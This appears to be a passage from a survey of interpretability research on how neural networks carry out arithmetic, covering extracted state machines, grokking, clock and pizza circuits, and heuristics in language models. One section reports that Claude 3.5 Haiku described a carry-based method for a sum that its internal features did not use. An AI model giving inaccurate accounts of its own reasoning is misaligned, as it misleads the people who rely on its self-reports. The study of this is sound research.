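The first method groups similar internal states. The trained network runs on its own over a sample of inputs, and a program records *h* at every step. The program puts any two values of *h* closer than a chosen distance into the same group, and each group becomes a state of the machine. If the same state and symbol lead to two different groups, the program merges those groups. If they lead to two different actions, the distance was too large, so the program halves it and starts again. The method never uses the expert's internal states.

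The second method applies to softmax DFSTs, whose tables consist of probabilities. Each column of A gives the probability of moving from one state to each of the others. Further training adds a penalty of 1 − Σ *p*² for each column. The penalty is 0.42 for a column split 0.7 and 0.3, and zero for a column with a single 1. Over 5,000 updates, the weight of the penalty rises from 0.00001 to 100,000, which pushes nearly all the probability in each column onto one entry. Taking the largest entry in every column then gives a discrete machine.

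| Task | States in the expert | States after grouping | States after sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 11 | 22 | 17 |
| Binary multiplication | 32 | 61 | 52 |
| Decimal addition | 19 | 52 | – |
| Decimal multiplication | 108 | 182 | – |
| Universal interpreter | 15 | 44 | 28 |

The extracted machines have more states than the experts because they use separate states for some situations that the experts handle with one. For example, while the binary adder from the first method takes a 0 back to the marker, it is in one state at the first blank cell and another at later ones, whereas the expert uses the same state for all of them. The learned machine reads, writes and moves exactly as the expert does but organises its memory differently. Whether the two execute the same algorithm depends on whether the algorithm's description includes the hidden states or only the visible steps.

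### Why training avoided a faulty adder

The extracted machines may also help explain why training favours the correct procedure over the faulty 14-state adder that fits every short trace. That adder replaces the expert's first state with a counter, which counts the digits of the first number and stops at the fourth. Papazov and colleagues also built a 38-state multiplier that stops at the sixth digit.

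Their larger softmax networks had two or three times as many internal states as the expert and could have represented either faulty machine. Yet five of six passed the harder test on binary addition, and five of six passed it on multiplication. Papazov and colleagues infer that, with this design and these starting weights, gradient descent has a useful bias towards rules that keep working.

They don't know where the bias comes from, but it does not seem to be a preference for the fewest states, since the correct adders they extracted have 17 and 22 states, more than the faulty one. A counter may be hard to learn for another reason, such as needing separate weights for each position when one set would fit all. That explanation has not been tested.

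### Eight proofs and what they cover

Papazov and colleagues give eight proofs that extracted machines are equivalent to the experts, five for machines from the first method and three for machines from the second. Each proof divides the expert's run into phases, such as "take a 0 back to the marker" or "pass on a carry", and lists the states that the extracted machine may be in during each phase. It then checks that on every symbol that can occur, both machines write the same symbol, make the same move and enter matching phases. Machines that start in matching phases therefore write the same symbols and make the same moves at every step.

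This takes 27 phases and 50 checks for the binary adder from the first method, and 207 phases and 1,509 checks for decimal multiplication. A computer program can do these checks, but the proof must also show that the phases cover every run, whatever the length of the numbers. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra generated the proofs, and Papazov and colleagues verified the arguments themselves. Any remaining mistake is more likely to be in the general arguments than in the tables, which software has checked.

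The interpreter's proofs cover every Turing machine that uses the symbols 0, 1 and blank, on every input of at least one symbol. The machine from the first method cannot take its first step on an empty input, because none of its sample runs began on a blank cell and it therefore has no rule for that case. The machine from the second method has a rule for every symbol and also handles empty inputs.

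A proof about an extracted machine applies to the trained network only if the network always behaves like the machine. For the first method, Papazov and colleagues have to assume that no further run would change the extracted machine. Their evidence is that it stopped changing as they added runs. The machine for binary addition was stable after 4 of 100 runs, but the one for decimal multiplication was still changing until run 1,870 of 2,000, so the evidence for it is much weaker. They also chose most of those 2,000 inputs to exercise the expert's procedure.

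For the second method, they assume that *h* always stays close to a list with a single 1. If ε is the largest distance from such a list, μ the smallest lead of a right action over its rivals and ρ the largest rounding error in a score, the network always acts like the machine when

μ > ε + 2ρ.

After sharpening, each column of the arithmetic networks has an entry within about 0.00000012 of 1, but nothing in the update restores *h* to a single 1. If every step lost that much, the correct state would keep only about 0.25 per cent of its weight after 50 million steps. This does not seem to happen, since some softmax networks completed runs of that length even before sharpening. Lost weight may return when two states lead to the same next state, but nobody has proved that it always does.

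### What the learner did not have to find

The Neural GPU had to learn a method of adding from the answers alone. The DFST was trained on every step of a method that a person had designed, and it had a grid for storing data. It had to infer the hidden states that explain the expert's visible actions, which is harder than memorising a table of labelled transitions but much easier than inventing long addition.

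Earlier researchers had tried a similar setup with less guidance. In 2015, Zaremba and Sutskever trained an LSTM to control heads on external tapes by rewarding it only for correct output. Zaremba and other colleagues later tried training with both rewards and an expert's actions on simple tasks such as copying and addition. According to Papazov and colleagues, a standard reward-learning method failed on most of those tasks without modifications.

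The size of the network also gave the learner some help, because Papazov and colleagues usually gave the DFST as many internal numbers as the expert has states. An exact match is not essential. For binary addition, networks with 8, 14 and 17 numbers also passed the harder test at 5,000 digits, and only one with 5 failed. Someone who does not know the expert's size could therefore choose a larger network than is probably needed.

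Softmax networks are the easiest to turn into discrete machines, but they could not fit even small sets of decimal traces. Sharp transitions, with probabilities close to 0 or 1, make the finished machine exact, but in these networks they appeared before training had found the right rules. The gradient then almost vanished and learning stopped.

Random traces may also omit a rule that the expert rarely uses, and the network then has no example of it. Papazov and colleagues have written sets of examples that cover every rule of each expert, but they have not yet trained networks on these sets.

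## What procedures have been found inside trained networks?

Papazov and colleagues trained their controllers on a known procedure, so they knew which steps to look for afterwards. A network trained only on questions and answers has to find its own method, which researchers must then identify. They often use arithmetic because they know several ways of doing it and can say what each would look like inside a network.

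### Filling in a table

The best understood case is modular addition, in which numbers wrap round at a fixed value *p*, the modulus. Modulo 12, 10 + 3 is 1, just as three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. There are only *p* × *p* pairs of numbers to add, so all the answers fit in a square table.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of such a table and tested them on the rest. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol that showed neither its digits nor its size. One network, trained on half the table for division modulo 97, got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 training steps, but showed very little evidence of generalizing to the other half until step 100,000. It took almost a million steps to do equally well on both. Power and colleagues named this delayed generalization "grokking".

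The delay grew quickly as the training data shrank. When the networks learned from 25 to 30 per cent of a table for combining rearrangements of five objects, removing another 1 per cent of the entries lengthened the median delay by 40 to 50 per cent. With weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, the networks needed less than half as many examples as with most other adjustments. For one formula, *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, the networks only memorised their examples, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table.

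The delay before the late jump is poor evidence on its own that the network discovers an algorithm at that moment. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced the same delay with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it for arithmetic. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it even in linear regression, which fits a weighted sum to data.

### Addition by rotation

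In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined a one-layer transformer trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 pairs of numbers modulo 113. They concluded that it uses a four-step method that turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. The angle for a number *a* is *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. The whole number *k*, called the frequency, is the number of times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle.

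1. The embedding, a table that turns each input symbol into a list of numbers, supplies the sine and cosine of *wa* and *wb*.
2. The attention layer and the ReLU units after it combine these into the cosine and sine of the total angle, using cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* · cos *wb* − sin *wa* · sin *wb* and a similar identity for the sine.
3. The output weights give every possible answer *c* the score cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is a weighted sum of the two values from the second step.
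4. The network adds up the scores for several frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

With *p* = 7, *k* = 1, *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, the correct answer is 1, since 3 + 5 = 8 is one more than 7. The score for each possible answer *c* is cos(2π(8 − *c*)/7).

| Answer *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

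One frequency is enough here because the right answer leads by 0.38. With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are so close that the lead is only about 0.0015, and a tiny error could reverse it. Choosing another frequency does not help, because 113 is prime and some wrong answer is always one step away on the circle. With *k* = 14, for example, the closest wrong answers are 8 too high or too low.

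Combining frequencies helps separate the right answer from the wrong ones. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.9985 with *k* = 14 but −0.99 with *k* = 35, because the second circle puts it almost opposite the right answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied relied on five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is off by 16, scores 2.59.

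The lead is then about 2.4, so the network chooses correctly as long as every total is off by less than 1.2. A network can therefore give exact answers on a finite set of inputs by computing approximate totals and choosing the largest, and here anyone can check all 12,769 inputs. Siegelmann and Sontag's stack needed exact weights because each step fed its errors into the next, whereas this network makes only one pass. But it works for only one modulus, and addition modulo 127 would need a new embedding and new output weights.

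### Removing parts of the network

Periodic patterns could exist in a network without affecting its answers, like the idle unit that looked like a carry. So Nanda and colleagues changed the network and measured its loss on the task. A lower loss means the network assigns higher probability to the right answers, and random guessing among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
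| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the components of the scores at the five frequencies | 0.00000007 |
| Replace the scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines | 0.00000005 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the ReLU layer that carry the five sines and cosines | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Keeping only the parts of the network that the explanation mentions slightly improves its performance, while removing them makes it worse than guessing. The explanation also uses the Fourier transform, a standard mathematical tool that splits a pattern into waves, rather than a flexible map trained to find the algorithm. The theorem that such maps can find any algorithm is therefore less of a concern here.

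The account is incomplete. The five cosines explain 95 per cent of the variation in the scores. Of the 512 ReLU units, 433 respond mainly to a single frequency, and replacing them with simple formulas raises the loss by only 3 per cent, but the other 79 fit less well. Kantamneni and Tegmark, who later looked for the same method in language models, also remark that Nanda and colleagues could not isolate the multiplication in the second step.

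Removing the five frequencies at different stages of training showed when the network came to depend on them. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, removing them made no difference, because the network was memorising. From then until about pass 9,400, removing them increasingly damaged the network's answers on the training examples, although its accuracy on new sums stayed low. The network answered new sums correctly only in the next phase, when weight decay removed the memorised answers.

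The network therefore had a working circuit for addition well before this showed in its answers, and for thousands of passes it had two methods at once. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes the delay as a competition between these two circuits. During such a period, there is no simple answer to the question of which one the network implements.

Other kinds of network learn similar methods. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained an image generator to produce a picture of the sum. The generator learned after the same kind of delay, and the same trigonometric identities explained its internal values well. This analysis covers a simple setting in which each number has only one picture.

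### Clock and pizza

The method that Nanda and colleagues found later became known as the clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a small change in a network's design can lead it to learn a different method. They trained two transformers on addition modulo 59, and both got every sum right. One was ordinary, and the other had constant attention, so it could not change how much weight it gave to each input.

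The ordinary transformer used the clock method. The other transformer also placed the numbers on circles, but it took the point halfway between the two inputs. On a clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies on the line that joins 2 to 8. So do the midpoints of 12 and 4 and of 7 and 9. All three pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, and every other sum has a different line. To get the sum, the network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint. The method is called the pizza because the regions around the lines look like slices.

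| Method | Score for answer *c* | Operation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*) | Multiplying values from the two inputs |
| Pizza | \|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)\| · cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*) | Taking absolute values |

Two ReLU units can compute an absolute value, since |*x*| = R(*x*) + R(−*x*). Absolute values help the network double the midpoint's angle, which is half the angle of the sum. A simple way to do this is to approximate cos 2*t* by |cos *t*| − |sin *t*|, with an error of up to about 0.17. The network Zhong and colleagues examined uses a more complicated approximation.

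Because of the extra factor in its score, the pizza method has trouble with two numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 5 and 11 on a clock face. Their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. The network compensates by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one are not opposite on another. Zhong and colleagues found that the network was 100 per cent accurate with six circles, but only 32.8 per cent accurate when they left it with one.

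The researchers also used this weakness to tell the two algorithms apart, since only in a pizza network should the score of the right answer depend on how far apart the inputs are. In the network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the outputs for each of the three main circles, compared with about 75 per cent for the clock formula. The two trained networks are therefore weakly but not strongly equivalent, at least if the description of the algorithm includes how the angles combine.

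A looser description would cover both, since each network places numbers on circles, scores every answer with cosines and picks the one with the highest total. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that networks share an algorithm at a similarly abstract level, even though earlier work had found that networks of different designs learn different circuits and use different numbers of frequencies.

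Zhong and colleagues' other results make it harder to generalise from either network. They trained many transformers that reached perfect accuracy, but only 34 per cent of those with one layer placed the numbers on clear circles. With two to four layers, the share was between 6 and 12 per cent. Some of the others placed the numbers along a line or a twisted curve in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues left the methods these networks use for later study. Even for this small task, perhaps only a minority of trained networks use the two methods that researchers understand best.

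### Multiplication in the wrong coordinates

Modular multiplication seemed to work differently. Networks learned it after the same delay, but researchers looking for waves in the weights found nearly every frequency instead of a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the choice of coordinates.

If *p* is prime, every number from 1 to *p* − 1 is a power of a single number *g*, modulo *p*. The exponent is the number's discrete logarithm. For *p* = 7 and *g* = 3, the powers *g*¹ to *g*⁶ are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1.

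| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

To multiply 2 by 6 modulo 7, one can write them as powers of 3, add the exponents (2 + 3 = 5), and look up the fifth power of 3, which is 5 modulo 7, as is 12. In general, multiplying nonzero numbers modulo a prime *p* amounts to adding their exponents modulo *p* − 1. When *The Discrete-Log Clock* arranged the numbers by exponent instead of by size, the crowded spectrum reduced to a few frequencies, and the units formed clear groups.

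Power and colleagues had already noticed that the two tasks are the same for a network that receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, because the multiplication table for nonzero numbers modulo *p* is an addition table modulo *p* − 1 with the labels changed. The network's embedding can store each number's place on the circle, as a lookup table would, and the rest of the network can then add angles without having to calculate any logarithms.

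### How language models add

Nobody designs a language model to do arithmetic, but its training text contains sums. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models answer questions with two numbers, such as 226 − 68, mainly using patching, a kind of interchange intervention. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads bring the numbers to the last position, and ReLU-like units in the later layers then produce the answer.

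About 200 units in each of 16 layers accounted for most of the network's performance on each operation. Many of these units responded to a recognisable pattern and raised the scores of answers consistent with it. One responded to subtractions whose result was between 150 and 180. Others responded when both numbers were odd, or when one number was in a certain range. For 226 − 68, many such units each add a little to the score of 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and contrast it with both memorisation and a robust algorithm.

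They tested the idea by switching off all the units that belonged to one heuristic. On questions where that heuristic applied, accuracy fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points. It fell less on other questions. Accuracy dropped much further when they chose which units to switch off separately for each question, using only the heuristics that should apply to it. On average, more heuristics applied to the questions that the model got wrong, so a shortage of heuristics didn't cause the errors, but those heuristics added slightly less to the right answer's score.

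Nikankin and colleagues also followed Pythia-6.9B through training. The heuristics appeared gradually, and switching off 25 of the relevant units per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage they examined. They found no sign of an earlier method that the heuristics had replaced, or of a sudden change like the one in small networks.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion about two of the same models and a close relative of a third. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and found that the models represent each number by its size, along a straight line, and by its position on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Together, the line and circles form a kind of helix.

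The circles complement one another much as the five frequencies do. In a cosine score, neighbouring answers differ by only 0.002 on the circle of 100 but by 0.19 on the circle of 10. For 27 + 64, the circle of 10 can give the last digit, 1, and the circle of 100 can place the sum near 91. The line can distinguish 91 from 191, and no step carries a 1 from the ones column.

Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the model's internal state for the first number with the nearest point on the fitted helix. This had 86 per cent of the effect of copying the complete state, compared with 37 per cent for a curve with the same number of adjustable terms but no circles. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no causal effect, so the helix is not flexible enough to fit anything. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two helices to the last position, layers 14 to 18 build a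 helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the addition itself, though they suspect that layers 14 to 18 perform it using the same trigonometric identities as the clock. On three other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than a general statistical summary of the model's state, so the models may also represent numbers in other ways.

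### Rough and exact paths in Claude

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a replacement for its ReLU-like layers built from 30 million features, which are units that are active only occasionally and often correspond to something people can name. They then traced which features influenced which others on a given prompt and tested the result by changing features in the original model.

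Researchers found two paths that a trained network uses to add 36 and 59. In the path for rough size, a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 leads to a feature for sums near 92. In the path for the last digit, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95.

The rough estimate and the last digit can together determine the answer exactly, without a carry. If the estimate is off by less than 5, only one number within that distance has the right last digit. For an estimate of 92 and a last digit of 5, that number is 95, because 85 is 7 away. But the method gets harder to use as numbers grow. For ten-digit numbers, the estimate would have to be within 5 of a sum in the billions, while the carry rule still handles only one column at a time.

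Asked how it had got 95, Claude said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The features active when it produced the answer did not match this description. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to do them differently. A model's account of its own method is therefore weak evidence about which algorithm it executes. Claude gave the answer here in one word. If it wrote out the columns and carries first, those steps could affect the result.

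The model also uses the last-digit features outside plain sums. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, for example, it predicts the year of publication by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This shows that the feature supplies a last digit to later steps in more than one context, much as a subroutine does in a program.

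The three studies explain different amounts.

| Work | Models | What the explanation covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | In Llama 3 8B, the selected components give 96% of the full model's performance, and 91% of the most important units fit a heuristic | The remaining units, which show no clear pattern |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | In GPT-J, formulas based on the helix give about 75% of the performance of the real values in 4,587 units | How the helix for the sum comes about |
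| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | No overall figure for addition; satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts of all kinds that they tried | How attention chooses its targets, and whatever the replacement misses |

The percentages measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the explanations. A set of components can reproduce 96 per cent of a model's performance even if nobody understands how those components work.

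### Is a bag of heuristics an algorithm?

A bag of heuristics meets the definition of an algorithm. Each rule favours certain answers when the input has a certain pattern, and the model applies all the rules, adds up the scores and picks the answer with the highest total. But the function this algorithm computes is not quite addition, since the model gets some sums wrong. Nikankin and colleagues are best understood as claiming that the models do not execute any algorithm that is correct for addition in general.

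A method can have many small rules and still be reliable. The carry rule has eight and works for numbers of any length because it reuses them in each column. The heuristics in Llama 3 8B apply to whole numbers up to 1,000, each of which is a single token, so they have no columns to repeat over. Nikankin and colleagues say that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

A bag of heuristics can also be enough for a limited task. Nikankin and colleagues mention a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, which requires tracking how the board changes. Other researchers found that the network relied on many heuristics, and Nikankin and colleagues accept that these could be enough to predict legal moves reliably. They consider arithmetic different because no heuristic is likely to cover every possible result.

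The description of the network as following separate rules would be wrong if those supposedly separate rules are actually parts of one mechanism. Circles with periods of 2 and 10 would produce units that respond to even numbers or to sums ending in 5, so the same unit can count as a heuristic in one study and as part of a clock in another. The switching-off experiments do not show which is right, because damage to part of a circle would also affect some sums more than others.

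Rotating the circle of 10 by one step in the middle of a run would be a sharper test. If the units get their patterns from that circle, they would all shift together, and the last digit of the answer should go up by one for every pair of numbers. If the rules are independent, no single change should have that effect. Kantamneni and Tegmark's patching experiments support the shared mechanism, since a nine-term formula with circles restores most of the model's behaviour. But a quarter of the performance is unexplained and the central step is missing, so GPT-J could still combine a clock with other methods, as they acknowledge.

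Neither description includes the carry rule taught in school. This agrees with the earlier finding that Llama 3.1 8B adds almost as well without the two dimensions that seemed to represent the carry.

### Do clean results depend on small networks?

A sceptic can argue that most of what a large network does may have no tidy algorithm behind it. The clearest algorithms come from tiny networks trained only on modular arithmetic, usually with weight decay that favoured small weights. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures are specific to one task. In language models, which learn thousands of tasks at once, the explanations are partial and errors remain. Lindsey and colleagues describe their published examples as a biased sample of the cases where their tools worked.

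One reply is that failing to find structure is weak evidence that there is none. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied common methods of analysing brain data to a classic computer chip. Engineers understand the chip completely, so Jonas and Kording could check the results against how it actually works. The methods found patterns in the chip's activity but did not give a meaningful account of how it processes information. A researcher who relied on them might have concluded that the chip has no program.

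Similarly, the weights of a network trained on modular multiplication looked disorderly until someone arranged the numbers by exponent. For a large language model, nobody knows in advance which arrangement to try.

The reply does not show that hidden algorithms exist, however. The methods applied to the chip also produced results that looked informative and were not, which is a reason not to accept patterns too readily. Researchers can make a negative result more convincing by first testing their method on a network of similar size that contains a known algorithm, such as one with a program compiled into its weights. If the method reliably recovers that program but finds nothing comparable in a trained network, it is more likely that the trained network contains no such algorithm.

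## Is training a network a way of searching for programs?

The networks that learned to add by rotation were given addition problems and their answers, but no method. Gradient descent started from arbitrary weights and reached weights that carry out a method, which looks like a search for a program. Some researchers think that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, generally works this way. Others call it curve-fitting and see no need to mention programs.

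### Software 2.0

In 2017 Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's director of AI, called trained networks "Software 2.0". *Spaces of programs and synthesis* (Murfet, 2018) quotes the core of his essay, where he describes someone who writes Python or C++ as picking out one point in the space of possible programs, line by line. In Software 2.0, people instead specify what the program should do, for example with a set of inputs and outputs, and a computer searches for a program that does it. The computer searches only programs that differ in their weights, because gradient descent can search these efficiently.

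By this description, every training run is a search for a program, but so is fitting a straight line to points. Petricek, in *Is deep learning a new kind of programming*, compares written and trained programs by what people can do with them. He takes this approach from the physicist Percy Bridgman, who held that a concept is just a set of operations. For Bridgman, length measured with a ruler and length measured by the travel time of light are different concepts.

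| Operation | Written program | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Running it | A machine carries out a long sequence of instructions | The same |
| Constructing it | A person writes the logic | A procedure adjusts numbers to fit sample data |
| Understanding it | People read the code or ask whoever wrote it | It is unclear what would count as understanding |
| Verifying it | People can prove, perhaps laboriously, that it meets a specification | People can prove that it does its arithmetic correctly, but little about what the arithmetic achieves |

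A trained network is harder to understand than a written program, even though anyone can follow the instructions of either one by one. One reason is that the number of routes data can take through a network multiplies with every layer. Three layers of 100 units give a million routes from one input to one output, and a fourth layer makes it 100 million. Another reason is that somebody chose each line of a written program and may remember why, whereas explaining a single weight would require retracing the whole of training.

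Size explains part of the contrast. Petricek points out that proving a compiler correct is also very different from proving a few lines correct. He did not expect methods that work equally well on code and networks soon. The discrete machines that Papazov and colleagues extracted are a small exception, because mathematicians can prove things about them as they would about written programs.

### Simple programs made of small pieces

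Many researchers at AI companies, and many who study the insides of networks, now make a stronger claim than Karpathy's. They think deep learning succeeds because it finds simple programs that explain the data, and does so in a practical amount of time.

In this hypothesis, a program is a combination of simple pieces that each act on only a few inputs. A logic gate takes two or three bits, and the carry rule uses four copies of a piece that takes three digits, one for each column. Without this limit, a single piece could be a table of all the answers, like the 256-row lookup table, which takes eight input bits.

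The hypothesis is about a program that the weights determine, beyond the arithmetic that every network performs. The weights are like the settings an engineer chooses to turn a chip of general-purpose logic parts into a particular circuit.

### Solomonoff induction

The hypothesis compares training to Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of learning that Ray Solomonoff described in the 1960s. The learner starts with every possible program, gives each program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, and discards any that contradict the data. It then predicts the next observation by combining the remaining programs' predictions in proportion to their weights.

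Solomonoff's method can be used to answer Kripke's sceptic. A program for quus needs the instructions for plus and some extra ones for the exception, which applies to numbers from 57 up. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, quus starts with about a millionth of the weight of plus. Sums of numbers below 57 fit both programs, so seeing them doesn't change the ratio, and the learner expects 68 + 57 to be 125. But program length depends on the programming language, and in a language with quus as a basic instruction, plus might be the longer program.

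The method comes with a strong guarantee. Suppose some program of ℓ bits predicts the data perfectly. It never loses its weight of 2^−ℓ, and all the weights together add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another. The learner therefore gives the whole sequence of observations a probability of at least 2^−ℓ, which means that

Σ −log₂(probability of each observation, given the earlier ones) ≤ ℓ.

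Each observation to which the learner gave a probability of 50 per cent or less adds at least one bit to the sum. If the right program is 500 bits long, this can happen at most 500 times, however long the sequence is.

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, because it would have to solve the halting problem to know which programs ever produce an output. This is also how the method avoids Gold's theorem, in which an opponent defeats the learner by running a copy of it, since an uncomputable learner cannot be run. Versions with time limits are computable but take exponential time. If training a network resembles Solomonoff induction, gradient descent must get similar results without trying programs one by one, perhaps by building a program up gradually.

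### Indirect evidence

The most direct evidence comes from networks whose methods researchers have identified, such as those that do modular addition and InceptionV1, which classifies photographs. Chris Olah and colleagues reported in 2020 that InceptionV1's units for cars combine the outputs of units for wheels, windows and car bodies, and that the network uses the same edge detectors for many kinds of object. Such clear cases are rare, so supporters also appeal to more general facts.

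One is that networks manage with surprisingly few weights. DeVore, Howard and Micchelli proved in 1989 that any continuous method of approximating arbitrary smooth functions of *d* inputs to within ε needs roughly

ε^(−*d*/*r*)

adjustable numbers, where *r* measures how smooth the functions are. For an error of 0.1 and *r* = 1, that is 10 billion numbers for ten inputs and 10¹⁰⁰ for a hundred. Image classifiers have many more inputs than that and make do with millions of weights, so the functions they learn must be special in some way. Functions with short programs are good candidates, because a small network can reproduce any small logic circuit. But extreme smoothness would also explain it. If *r* were as large as *d*, ten numbers would be enough.

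Zhang and colleagues (2017) trained the same image network on real labels and on random ones. It fitted both, but did well on new images only after training on the real labels. According to the hypothesis that networks search for programs, training found a short program for the real labels and had to store a table for the random ones. Yet a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new image the label of the most similar old one, can also memorise random labels and still do fairly well on new images when given real labels. It does this without searching for programs, so the experiment cannot show that training a network involves such a search.

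Networks with different designs and starting weights also tend to develop similar internal representations when trained on the same images. A linear map can often translate one network's representation into another's. The networks may have found the same program, or their representations may just reflect the same statistics of the images. For modular addition, where researchers can check which method a network uses, Zhong and colleagues found two different methods, as well as many networks that seemed to use neither.

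### Obstacles to a precise version

Supporters of the hypothesis acknowledge that nobody can yet state it precisely. The difficulty is that programs are discrete but weights vary continuously. Suppose we gradually change the weights of a network that adds by carrying digits into those of a network that looks up answers. The outputs change smoothly, and there is no natural point at which one program becomes the other. Units that never become active may help explain how discrete programs relate to continuous weights. A network behaves as if these units were absent, so its effective size can change with its weights.

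It is also unclear how gradient descent could favour simple programs. The error it reduces depends on the network's answers, not on the length of any program. In the small networks trained on modular addition, weight decay favoured the general method over memorised answers, but nobody knows whether something similar explains the success of large networks. There is also no accepted explanation of why gradient descent, which only follows the local slope, so often reaches a good solution.

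### "Programs are functions"

Specialists use "program synthesis" to mean a family of techniques, about sixty years old, that search restricted sets of programs with logic solvers, random sampling or plain enumeration. They can object that training a network isn't program synthesis. The weaker claim that networks learn programs may seem trivial, because programs compute functions and learning a function from examples is curve-fitting. "Program induction" would be a less confusing name for learning programs from data.

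Supporters reply that they mean one kind of curve-fitting, training a network, behaves like a search for simple programs, not that searching for programs is a kind of curve-fitting. Fitting a polynomial does not behave this way, because somebody has already chosen the form of the answer. A network can represent almost any efficient computation, yet training still tends to find one that works on new data.

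The reply explains the claim but leaves it rather vague. Program synthesis also depends on assumptions that people build into the programming language. A critic can accept that networks, like biological evolution, find fairly simple, partly modular solutions without believing that these are close to the simplest. To defend the stronger claim, supporters would have to say how to measure the simplicity of a trained network's program, and then show that training favours simple programs more than other kinds of curve-fitting do.

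### The case for curve-fitting

*A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*, an essay whose title uses a mock-technical name for neural networks, defends the plainer description of training as fitting a function to data. It objects to thinking of training as raising an animal with a will of its own. A ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces, and training moves the pieces closer to the data. A famous 2013 system that learned to play Atari games sounds less mysterious in these terms. It replaced an older method's table, which recorded the value of every action in every situation, with a network that could also estimate values for situations it had not encountered.

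This description implies a limit on some networks. If a ReLU network receives a whole number as a single input, its output has finitely many bends and follows a straight line after the last one, so it cannot tell odd numbers from even ones once the numbers are large enough. But the hand-built network that adds four-bit numbers by carrying also computes a function made of flat pieces, so a network can fit this description and still execute an algorithm.

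The essay is also closer to the program hypothesis than its tone suggests. It says that very large networks generalise well because they can represent "algorithmically simpler functions that fit the example pairs". It accepts that a network might turn out to implement an agent, although the author thinks it more likely that someone would deliberately build an agent with networks as parts.

### Are trained networks kernel machines?

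Pedro Domingos made the curve-fitting view more exact in 2020. A kernel machine answers a question by comparing it with its training examples:

*y*(*x*) = *b* + Σ *a*ᵢ · K(*x*, *x*ᵢ).

The kernel K measures how similar the new input *x* is to example *x*ᵢ, and *a*ᵢ determines how much that example counts. Domingos argued that every model trained by gradient descent is approximately of this kind. His argument starts from a single small training step, which changes the output for *x* by about

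−η · Σ *e*ᵢ · K(*x*, *x*ᵢ), where K(*x*, *x*ᵢ) = Σ (∂*y*(*x*)/∂*w*) · (∂*y*(*x*ᵢ)/∂*w*).

The sum in K runs over the weights, and *e*ᵢ is the slope of the error with respect to the output for example *i*. Two inputs count as similar if changing the weights affects their outputs in similar ways. The final output is the starting output plus the contributions from the examples, added up over all the steps.

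For the linear unit that learns to add, the slopes are the two inputs, so the similarity of 11 + 6 and 22 + 13 is 11 × 22 + 6 × 13 = 320. With both weights at 0.9, the unit outputs 31.5 for 22 + 13. One step on the example 11 + 6, with η = 0.001 and *e* = −3.4, raises that output by 0.001 × 3.4 × 320, or about 1.1, to 32.6. More steps on varied examples take it to 35.

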